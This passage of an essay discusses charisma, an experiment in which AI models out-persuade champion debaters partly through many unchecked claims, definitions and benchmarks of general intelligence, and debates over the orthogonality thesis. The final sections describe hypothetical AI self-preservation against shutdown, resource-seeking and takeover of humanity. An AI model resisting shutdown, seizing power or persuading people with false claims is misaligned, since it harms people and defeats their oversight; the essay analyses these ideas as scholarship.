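Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. It suggests that charisma works better on people who watch it together, although there is only weak evidence that the effect is larger there than in the second row. In a separate study, the researchers added charismatic tactics to written messages and found no effect. They also cite another team's experiment, in which a short charismatic text did make online workers try harder.

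Antonakis and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which giving is satisfying in itself. A player who gives *a* points gets her material payoff plus

c × (γ + δ × total given by the others) × ln(a)

Here *c* is the speaker's charisma, γ is how much she cares about giving whatever the others do, and δ is how much more she cares when they give too. If all four players are alike, and none reaches the limit of 20, each gives

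a* = cγ ÷ (1 − 0.4 − 3cδ)

Suppose γ is 3 and δ is 0.1. With *c* at 1, everyone gives 10 points. If *c* rises to 1.1, a player would give 11 if the others still gave 10. But the others also give more, which makes her want to give even more, and everyone ends up giving about 12.2. A slightly better speech can therefore have a large effect on a group.

In this model, the speech changes what people want, whereas the judge's beliefs changed and her aims stayed the same. Its authors rightly call the model ad hoc, because it assumes that charisma makes giving more satisfying without explaining why. Still, it makes testable predictions. It implied that adding the hospital would widen the gap between the two speeches, but the gap shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3.

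### When people notice the charm

The café owner asked the official about the sailing boat in his photograph. Suppose he thinks half the applicants who visit him are friendly people and half just want a permit. Friendly applicants ask about the boat with probability 0.6, and the others with probability 0.1. After she asks, he should put the chance that she is friendly at 0.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 86 per cent. Suppose a website then advises applicants to ask about the boat, and those who just want a permit also start asking with probability 0.6. Her question is then no longer evidence that she is friendly, and his estimate stays at 50 per cent.

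So when charm works as evidence of goodwill, it stops working once the audience believes the speaker would have been just as charming without any goodwill. The prosecutor's test results, however, are evidence whatever his motive for ordering the tests.

But people also enjoy charm for its own sake. Guests know that a waiter is friendly partly for the tips, and they still like him and come back. The speaker doesn't have to be sincere either, at least for one afternoon. The Birmingham workers expected to hear from an organiser, but the man who moved them to stuff more envelopes was a professional actor with a script. We can't tell from the experiment how they would have worked if they had known. We also can't tell how much a speaker's standing matters, because the same unknown man gave both speeches. A nurse who had spent twenty years on the ward might have achieved more with the plain version.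 Leaders whom people see every day have less room for pretence. Antonakis and colleagues argue in their review that leaders who say one thing and do another eventually lose their credibility and their effect.

People who keep checking whether they are being charming often become stiff, like the shy candidate at his interview. The owner may do better if she forgets the permit and takes an interest in the other person. Like seeking novelty in the maze, this may be the best policy for reaching the goal, but to follow it she has to care about something besides the permit while she is talking.

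### Machines against champion debaters

AI persuaders have no face and no reputation with the people they talk to, so they are a good test of how far persuasion can go without charisma. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to win over 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

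The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by giving information. The table shows how many points each human group moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
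| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. (The AI's lead of 4.1 points over them comes from the second experiment alone.)

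The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

Slowing the AI down also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The people in the chats could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory doesn't cover persuasion by false claims, because the judge in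 their example could trust every result she saw.

Rapport seems to have mattered less. People rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. They also found it more human, although it persuaded them less. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. These results favour the volume of claims as the explanation, but they don't prove it, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together and also lowered the ratings for warmth.

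In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the chat, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but people also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the effects of facts and warmth are harder to separate here.

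Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

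### What typed chats leave out

No persuader in these experiments could use their voice, face or physical presence, so the three non-verbal tactics were unavailable. This may have removed the best human persuaders' advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that speech might favour humans, but cite two earlier studies that suggest otherwise. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. In the other, attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

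A larger omission is the relationship between the persuader and the person being persuaded. The persuaders were strangers, and messages from friends can be unusually effective. A doctor who has treated a family for years can change what they do with one sentence instead of 37 claims. The experiments also measured agreement with one proposal, whereas the shopkeepers who follow the café owner will support her on proposals she hasn't yet made. To test whether an AI could acquire that kind of authority, researchers would have to let people who know it is an AI deal with it for months, and see whether they begin to act on its word without asking for reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

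### Reducing persuasion and reducing charisma

Persuasion comes close to reducing to instrumental rationality in all four senses. We can judge it by how far it changes beliefs or actions as the persuader wanted, though by that standard a false claim that works is as good as a true one. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor and a judge who both maximise expected utility, and the prosecutor plans his investigation as a means to convictions. Engineers could also produce persuasion by training a model with the change in someone's opinion after a 14-minute chat as the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts partly because people could use them, with the outcomes attached, to train persuasive models. Their experiments used general-purpose models and instructions, so the results don't show how much such training would add.

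Charisma is harder to reduce to instrumental rationality. If it is a kind of signalling, a leader can be very charismatic in front of people who reject her values and achieve nothing she wants. If it is authority that followers grant, a charismatic leader has won followers, but they may expect her to lead them somewhere she never meant to go. We can describe the followers as maximising utility only if we allow a leader's speech to change what they value. Planning can produce the outward tactics of charisma, as the actor's script shows, but the owner was charming when talking about boats without planning to be.

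Nobody has tested whether an AI system could gain charismatic authority by being trained with rewards. Each trial would take months, because the reward would have to depend on whether people kept following the system. And if people learned that it was friendly because engineers had rewarded it for gaining followers, they might dismiss its friendliness as a tactic.

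## Whether a human-equivalent AI needs every human skill

An AI without charisma might use other means to achieve whatever a charismatic person can. It might also become charismatic without any special training. If general intelligence is a single capacity, a machine with enough of it should learn to charm people as readily as it learns chess. But a machine could have most of the abilities that make up intelligence and still lack charisma if those abilities are separate.

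### Why human test scores go together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common, such as defining words and rotating shapes. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, *g*, which contributes to every score. In his simplest model, the correlation between two tests *i* and *j* is the product of their correlations with *g*:

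r(i, j) = λ(i) × λ(j)

Suppose *g* alone explains why test scores correlate. If word definitions correlate with *g* at 0.8 and shape rotation at 0.6, the two tests should correlate with each other at 0.48. A dozen tests make 66 pairs, and this model has only 12 numbers to fit them with, so it could easily fail. Real scores fit it roughly, with some extra correlation between similar tests.

Positive correlations between test scores don't show that people have a single capacity. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many independent abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes, and every test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5 although nothing in the mind corresponds to *g*.

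Many psychologists accept a hierarchy of abilities, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and hearing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. But *g* describes how people differ from one another. If everybody had identical abilities, their scores wouldn't vary and there would be no *g* to find, even if nobody had become less intelligent. So even a very strong *g* among humans is little evidence of which abilities a machine must have.

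### One number for all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a goal because it gives the agent rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

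Suppose there are only three environments: two guessing games that take 5 bits each to describe, and chess, which takes 12. A program that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. A simple learner that earns 0.6 in each guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.0375, more than 150 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low.

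An environment with people in it presumably takes far more bits to describe than a guessing game, so it gets far less weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. An agent could therefore alienate everyone it met with hardly any effect on its score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score very high, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

A single score can also combine several capacities, as a decathlete's total combines points for running, jumping and throwing. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, some of which humans may lack. Their definition therefore gives no reason to think a highly intelligent machine must be charming.

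Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, began turning the measure into a practical test. K also depends on the programming language, which is a deeper problem. A different language might shorten one environment's description by 10 bits, which multiplies its weight by about 1,000. Legg and Hutter expected such differences to be small for reasonable languages, but Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective.

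### A core or a collection

Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence has a small general core. Our ancestors never needed rockets, so natural selection can't have given us a separate ability to design them, yet people have landed on the Moon. Our line also split from the chimpanzees' only about six million years ago, which left little time for many complicated new parts to evolve. On this view, the core that helped hunter-gatherers make tools and outwit each other also lets us do physics, and a machine with such a core would learn charm whenever charm was useful.

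The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks our main advantage over chimpanzees is that we save and share what others have worked out. Nobody who grew up without teachers or books would build a rocket. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for average ability over many mental tasks, and that it grows through many separate improvements. In a 2011 blog post, he compared the hope for one great breakthrough in intelligence to the hope for a grand theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once.

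Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had taken a similar view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a large number of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself, and thought its power came from their variety. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied what such a collection, which he calls an "adaptive toolbox", might contain. One tool is the rule that if you recognise only one of two cities, you should guess that it is the larger. When he and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people, about two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans were right, though many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio. The rule would do badly with towns that are famous for a disaster, so something has to choose the right tool for each case. Someone who believes that intelligence has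 a core will say that this chooser is the core, but people may simply learn from experience which tool works where.

Language models give some support to both sides. The same training made them better at law, poetry and programming, which suggests that one general method of learning can produce many different skills. But they learned from a huge amount of knowledge that people had already worked out, which supports Hanson's view.

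In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by learning rather than skill. He defined it as how efficiently a system uses its experience and built-in knowledge to gain new skills over some range of tasks. If one beginner reaches a certain standard at chess after 200 games and another reaches it after two million, they are equally good at chess, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. A human-equivalent AI would then not need to be charming at first, as long as it could become charming with about as much practice as a person needs. A language model that converses well after reading more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes has the skill but has not shown this efficiency.

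### Against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that general intelligence forms a scale. They too define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but point out that there are very many kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Suppose one system scores 9 for arithmetic and 3 for conversation, and another scores 5 for arithmetic and 6 for conversation. If the two skills count equally, the first system has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If conversation counts double, the second system does, about 5.7 to 5.

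They also think it is arbitrary to use people as the standard. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would soon fail at almost everything in the deep sea. Every intelligence is narrow in some ways, which is a good argument against ranking a dolphin, a person and a chatbot on a single scale.

The objection doesn't rule out all comparisons. A system that does at least as well as another at everything will rank at least as high under any choice of weights. And if scores on different skills rise and fall together, as they do among people, averaging them loses little information. The objection is strongest for systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, as current AI systems are, so calling one of them "human-equivalent" means little until we specify in what respect.

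### Three kinds of equivalence

Suppose a hotel wants an AI to take over from its night receptionist. It might be asking for any of three things.

- *The same results*: guests get into their rooms, pay and come back. A box of keys and a good booking system may be enough.
- *The same work to the same standard*: the AI answers the phone, calms the man whose room has flooded and writes the report, all as well as the receptionist did.
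- *The same profile of abilities*: the AI matches the receptionist in memory, reasoning, hearing and so on, whether or not the night's work calls for them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a profile of cognitive abilities to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter definition, in which an AI must be indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. She observes that engineers would have to make today's chatbots worse at some things to meet it.

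We also have to say which people the AI must match. An AI with the skills of one well-educated adult would be no use as a surgeon or an architect, but one that could do the work of every profession would be far beyond any individual.

### From human problems to human skills

Someone who thinks a human-equivalent AI needs all four practical skills might argue like this:

- *Range*: a human-equivalent AI can solve every practical problem that people can solve.
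- *Practice*: people solve some of these problems by communicating, charming others, having ideas and experimenting.
- *No substitutes*: if people solve a problem by using a skill, nothing can solve it without that skill.
- *Conclusion*: a human-equivalent AI must be able to communicate, charm, create and experiment.

If "human-equivalent" means having the same abilities as a human, the argument is unnecessary, because the AI has those abilities by definition. If it means achieving the same results, *Range* is true by definition and *Practice* is plainly true, so the argument depends on whether *No substitutes* is true.

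As stated, *No substitutes* is false. Suppose the town automatically approves any permit application left unanswered for 28 days. An AI that has read the rules could apply during the permit office's busiest week and get the café owner's tables approved without charming anyone. Models have also been more persuasive than champion debaters, apparently because they made so many claims.

A computer can sometimes do without insight too. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, discusses the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard when two opposite corners are cut off. One can try one arrangement after another, or notice that it's impossible because each domino covers one red square and one black one, and the missing corners are both red. A fast computer can solve the puzzle without noticing this, at least on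 an ordinary board. But a complete 8 by 8 board can be covered in about 13 million ways, and a 12 by 12 board in about 53 million billion, so trying every arrangement soon becomes hopeless as boards get larger.

Substitutes for experiment often depend on earlier experiments. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that biologists might have spent years determining in a laboratory. DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had already determined that way.

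Communication is the hardest of the four skills to do without. If only an architect's client knows that she wants a quiet room for her piano, someone has to ask her or watch how she lives. If a sale needs her consent, she has to be able to give or refuse it. An AI could do all this through a tick-box form, so it needs some exchange of signals, but not necessarily conversation that people would enjoy.

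A defender of *No substitutes* might object that an AI with a substitute for a skill has the skill. If a machine runs through a million possible causes of bad bread and finds that the salt is to blame, its idea is new to it and saves the bread, so the defender can call the machine creative. This is fair, but it makes *No substitutes* true by definition. If we identify a skill by what it achieves, anything that achieves the same has the skill, and we learn nothing about how a human-equivalent AI would work. The premise is false if we instead identify a skill by how people do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw this distinction by calling an AI outwardly familiar if it acts as we do in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if the same mental processes lie behind what it does.

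A better argument that a human-equivalent AI needs every human skill is that it would face a wide range of problems. A loophole in one town's rules doesn't help in the next town, and an agent that faces thousands of different problems can't count on an easy workaround for each. This is plausible, and it suggests that a human-equivalent AI needs some general ability to find workarounds. But that ability might not resemble human communication, charisma, creativity or experiment.

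### Where there is no way round

Sometimes people want a thing done the human way. A taxi can cover 42 kilometres faster than any marathon runner, but a taxi ride doesn't count as running a marathon. Similarly, if customers sit at a café's long table to talk, an AI that kept one of them company would have to be good at conversation, even if it could pass on the same information more efficiently in another way.

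In other cases no skill would be enough. A widow who hopes her brother will come and sit with her wants him, not someone with his manner. If a machine can't give her that, it's because it isn't her brother, and a charming stranger couldn't either. These preferences can change, as when people came to accept recorded music at parties where they would once have hired a band.

Some tasks require a particular social standing. A medical student can't sign a prescription, however skilled she is, while an official can grant a café owner a pavement permit even if he knows less about pavements than she does. It seems right to exclude such tasks from a test of intelligence, because people fail them for lack of a licence. But charismatic authority is also a kind of standing, if it comes from followers. An AI might lack it because of what people think of machines, even if it spoke as well as any leader.

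Tasks that need a body are easier to delegate. A paralysed manager can get a house built by talking to builders, and an AI could do the same. Relying on people for physical work would make communication more important to the AI, since it would have to explain what it wanted and notice when somebody had misunderstood.

### Scoring ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues measured a model's profile of abilities by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, leaving out physical ones such as motor skill and touch, and made each of the ten worth 10 points out of 100. People score a model by checking what it can do across many small tasks, such as finding the missing letter in a word or recalling a conversation from the day before.

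| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so its overall score is at least as high however they are weighted. Other comparisons depend on the weights. A generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its marks to sensory and motor ability, so an AI with perfect reasoning but no way to sense or move would get only 50 per cent, however well it did on the ten abilities.

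The practical skills account for only nine points in this profile, so a system could lose them all and still score 91. Two points depend on understanding what other people know and believe, and six on producing ideas quickly, such as ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. The last depends on using feedback to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, which is the closest task to an experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that social intelligence is spread over the abilities, since reading a face takes vision and empathy takes common sense. But no task measures whether anyone liked the system or did what it suggested.

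Adding up the points also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent, whatever its total. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that an AI could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that rewards balance. One simple way is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its memory score is zero.

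Engineers partly make up for the missing memory by putting everything relevant into the text that the model reads before it answers. They also connect the model to a search engine because it often recalls facts incorrectly. Hendrycks and colleagues call such measures "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. For anyone who wants the same results, a contortion that works is as good as the real ability. But using text in place of memory has a serious practical problem, because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to jobs that last for weeks.

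*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition measures how many areas a system covers and doesn't require it to carry its abilities over to new conditions. Even a perfect profile would therefore leave this transfer untested.

### Whether models have a *g* of their own

In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained them better than one.

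A common factor among models may reflect how much computing power went into training them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac for the finding that this correlates strongly with a model's abilities. Abilities can rise together without one causing another, just as rich schools tend to have both better orchestras and better football teams. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or acquired expertise. Their tests covered knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, so they can't show whether charm or skill at experiment would rise with those abilities.

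A single model's abilities can be very uneven, even if better models are better at everything. In people, being good at one thing often predicts being good at similar things, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this doesn't hold for AI. In one of its examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, but Apple researchers found that adding such irrelevant details made models do much worse.

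The unevenness has several likely causes. Hendrycks and colleagues find models strongest in areas with plentiful training data, such as general knowledge and mathematics. They score zero on storing memories because engineers normally stop adjusting a model's weights once they release it, so it learns nothing lasting from its conversations. People have bodies and needs that require them to see, move, remember and get on with others from the start, so few healthy adults have gaps as wide as these. Our abilities also look even to us partly because we are used to our own gaps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody takes an optical illusion as proof that people lack general intelligence, so one silly mistake shouldn't count as proof that a machine lacks it.

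### Whole paid projects

An employer cares more about finished work than about a profile of skills. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index* that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost about $633. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

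When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8 per cent, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. These models also had better supporting software than earlier ones, so improvements in the models may account for only part of the rise. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra.

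These rates compare an AI with the freelancers as a group. A specialist in 3D animation would probably fail the architecture projects. An agent at 15.8 per cent may therefore already complete more of the index than any one person could, though it is still far behind the group as a whole.

The index also leaves out much of what the four skills are for. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it excludes physical labour, work that takes a long time to evaluate and anything that requires direct contact with the client. So an agent never has to ask what the client meant, talk her out of a bad idea or win her next commission. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two others are so well defined and self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean an AI could take over a profession.

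Models do better when the outcome is easy to verify. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 per cent of them, Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent, a gap of only four tasks between Carbon and Astra. These results may differ from those on the Remote Labor Index partly because the models are newer, as well as because the tasks are of a different kind.

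### What a score doesn't reveal

A machine could solve the checkerboard puzzle by noticing the colours or by trying every arrangement, and its answer would be the same either way. Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer insight from a correct answer. He also thinks current models can solve such puzzles only when somebody has already published the solution, but models have since solved open mathematical problems, which counts against this.

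People make the same inference about each other, usually with good reason. Someone who can define hard words has probably read a good deal and understood it, because few people memorise dictionaries. A model may have been trained on the test itself or on thousands like it, so its score can't be interpreted the same way.

An AI that matches human results by a different method may stop matching them when conditions change. *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones in photographs. It had learned, in part, to look for a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the pictures of malignant lesions. In a clinic that photographs every lesion beside a ruler, the network would raise many false alarms.

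The best way to find out which method a machine uses is therefore to change the conditions. On a much larger board, a machine that tries every arrangement would fail to solve Roitblat's puzzle, but one that uses the colours would still solve it. Likewise, if an AI keeps getting permits for cafés, the town could repeal its 28-day rule and see whether the AI still gets them.

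## Whether broad intelligence can serve any goal

An AI that gets permits for café owners could presumably also get them for a casino or a waste dump. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* compares the thesis to Hume's separation of reason from morality, but notes that the thesis uses the narrower notions of intelligence and final goals.

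"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in its memory, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent and could rewrite itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

### From the thesis to catastrophe

Bostrom uses the thesis against the assumption that a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people in nearly every field, would also be wise and kind. It might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom adds that some means are useful for almost any final goal, a claim he calls instrumental convergence. More computers would help the machine calculate more decimals, and being switched off would stop it. People might switch it off, and they use land and electricity that it could use, so it would have a reason to get rid of them even if it bore them no ill will. The best-known example is a machine that turns the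 whole world, including its inhabitants, into paperclips.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to support the modest claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike having power.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

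- *Singularity claim*: people may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- *Orthogonality*: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- *Conclusion*: superintelligent AI puts the survival of humanity at risk.

They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". Orthogonality is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Escaping human control would take general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. If the premises use the word in two senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

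Programs already play Go better than any human, and nobody fears them, because they can't consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that somebody could unplug it. To do that, it would have to change its idea of what is relevant, which is the difficulty behind the frame problem. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

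They argue that an AI with the general's breadth of view could also ask whether winning at Go matters. They list fourteen thoughts that a superintelligent Go player might have, to show how odd it would be if the AI couldn't ask this. The standard argument requires it to have four of them and supposedly rules out the other ten. The table paraphrases eight.

| Thoughts it supposedly can have | Thoughts it supposedly can't have |
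|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I'll rob a bank | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
| I can't win if somebody turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| The more power I have over the world, the better my chances | Taking over the world might make people suffer |
| I should kill everyone, since this would help me win | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

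The general is a weaker example than she seems, because although she redefines her problem many times a day, she always does so to win the war. Her job doesn't require her to ask whether her side ought to win, and brilliant generals have served appalling governments. The breadth of view that would make an AI dangerous may therefore be a different ability from questioning a final goal.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader offers a version of AIXI with limited computing time as a counterexample. It would be extremely intelligent in every environment and pursue its reward forever. The reply is that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but AIXI could get out of control without reasoning about them. The example shows only what is possible in theory, since even this version needs far too much computation to run.

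### Judging a goal by the goal one has

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as more than instrumental intelligence.

He answers the list of thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. A superintelligence could consider all fourteen, because we can. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Another of the ten thoughts is that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. For an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means winning more games. If it would win the same number either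 way, keeping the promise isn't better, and the agent's intelligence leads it to reject the thought.

A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but Häggström thinks it would rarely change the goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and changing it would lead to a thousand, it keeps the goal.

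A paperclip maximizer would change its goal if that led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures it and can read its code. If the maximizer refuses to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer therefore agrees to give up its old goal.

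People change their aims after reflection without any such threat. Häggström thinks this happens because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any, and try out different ones until something suits us. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause while still feeling hungry, so having a drive doesn't determine what someone will pursue.

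Häggström's reply works well for an agent with a definite goal. The café owner who wanted a livelier café couldn't use that goal to decide whether "livelier" meant busier or more talkative. An AI told to "run the café well" would have the same difficulty and would have to reflect on its goal to pursue it. People often give language models goals this vague. The models may reflect on them well or badly, but they can't settle every question by consulting the goals they already have.

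### A goal that never changes by definition

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't see that, by some more fundamental measure of value, protecting ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if the machine changed for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise paperclips.

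With this answer, no change of mind could count against him, just as one can invent a utility function for any behaviour. Suppose a machine makes paperclips for ten years, reads some philosophy and starts protecting wetlands. We can say its goal was always "paperclips first, then whatever philosophy recommends". The claim that all intelligence serves some goal has the same weakness. A student who wonders whether to become a doctor or a musician is serving a goal if finding out what is worth doing counts as one. But if it does, general intelligence could include all the reflection that Müller and Cannon describe and still be "instrumental".

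We can test whether broad intelligence can serve a goal only if we name the goal in advance. Engineers could train a system to make paperclips and check in many tests that it prefers them to every alternative offered. They could then let it think without a time limit about what is worth doing, and see whether it went back to making paperclips. We can't infer from the definition of a goal what the system would do.

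Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some intelligent agents could keep their goals, and Müller and Cannon haven't shown that this is impossible.

### If there are moral facts

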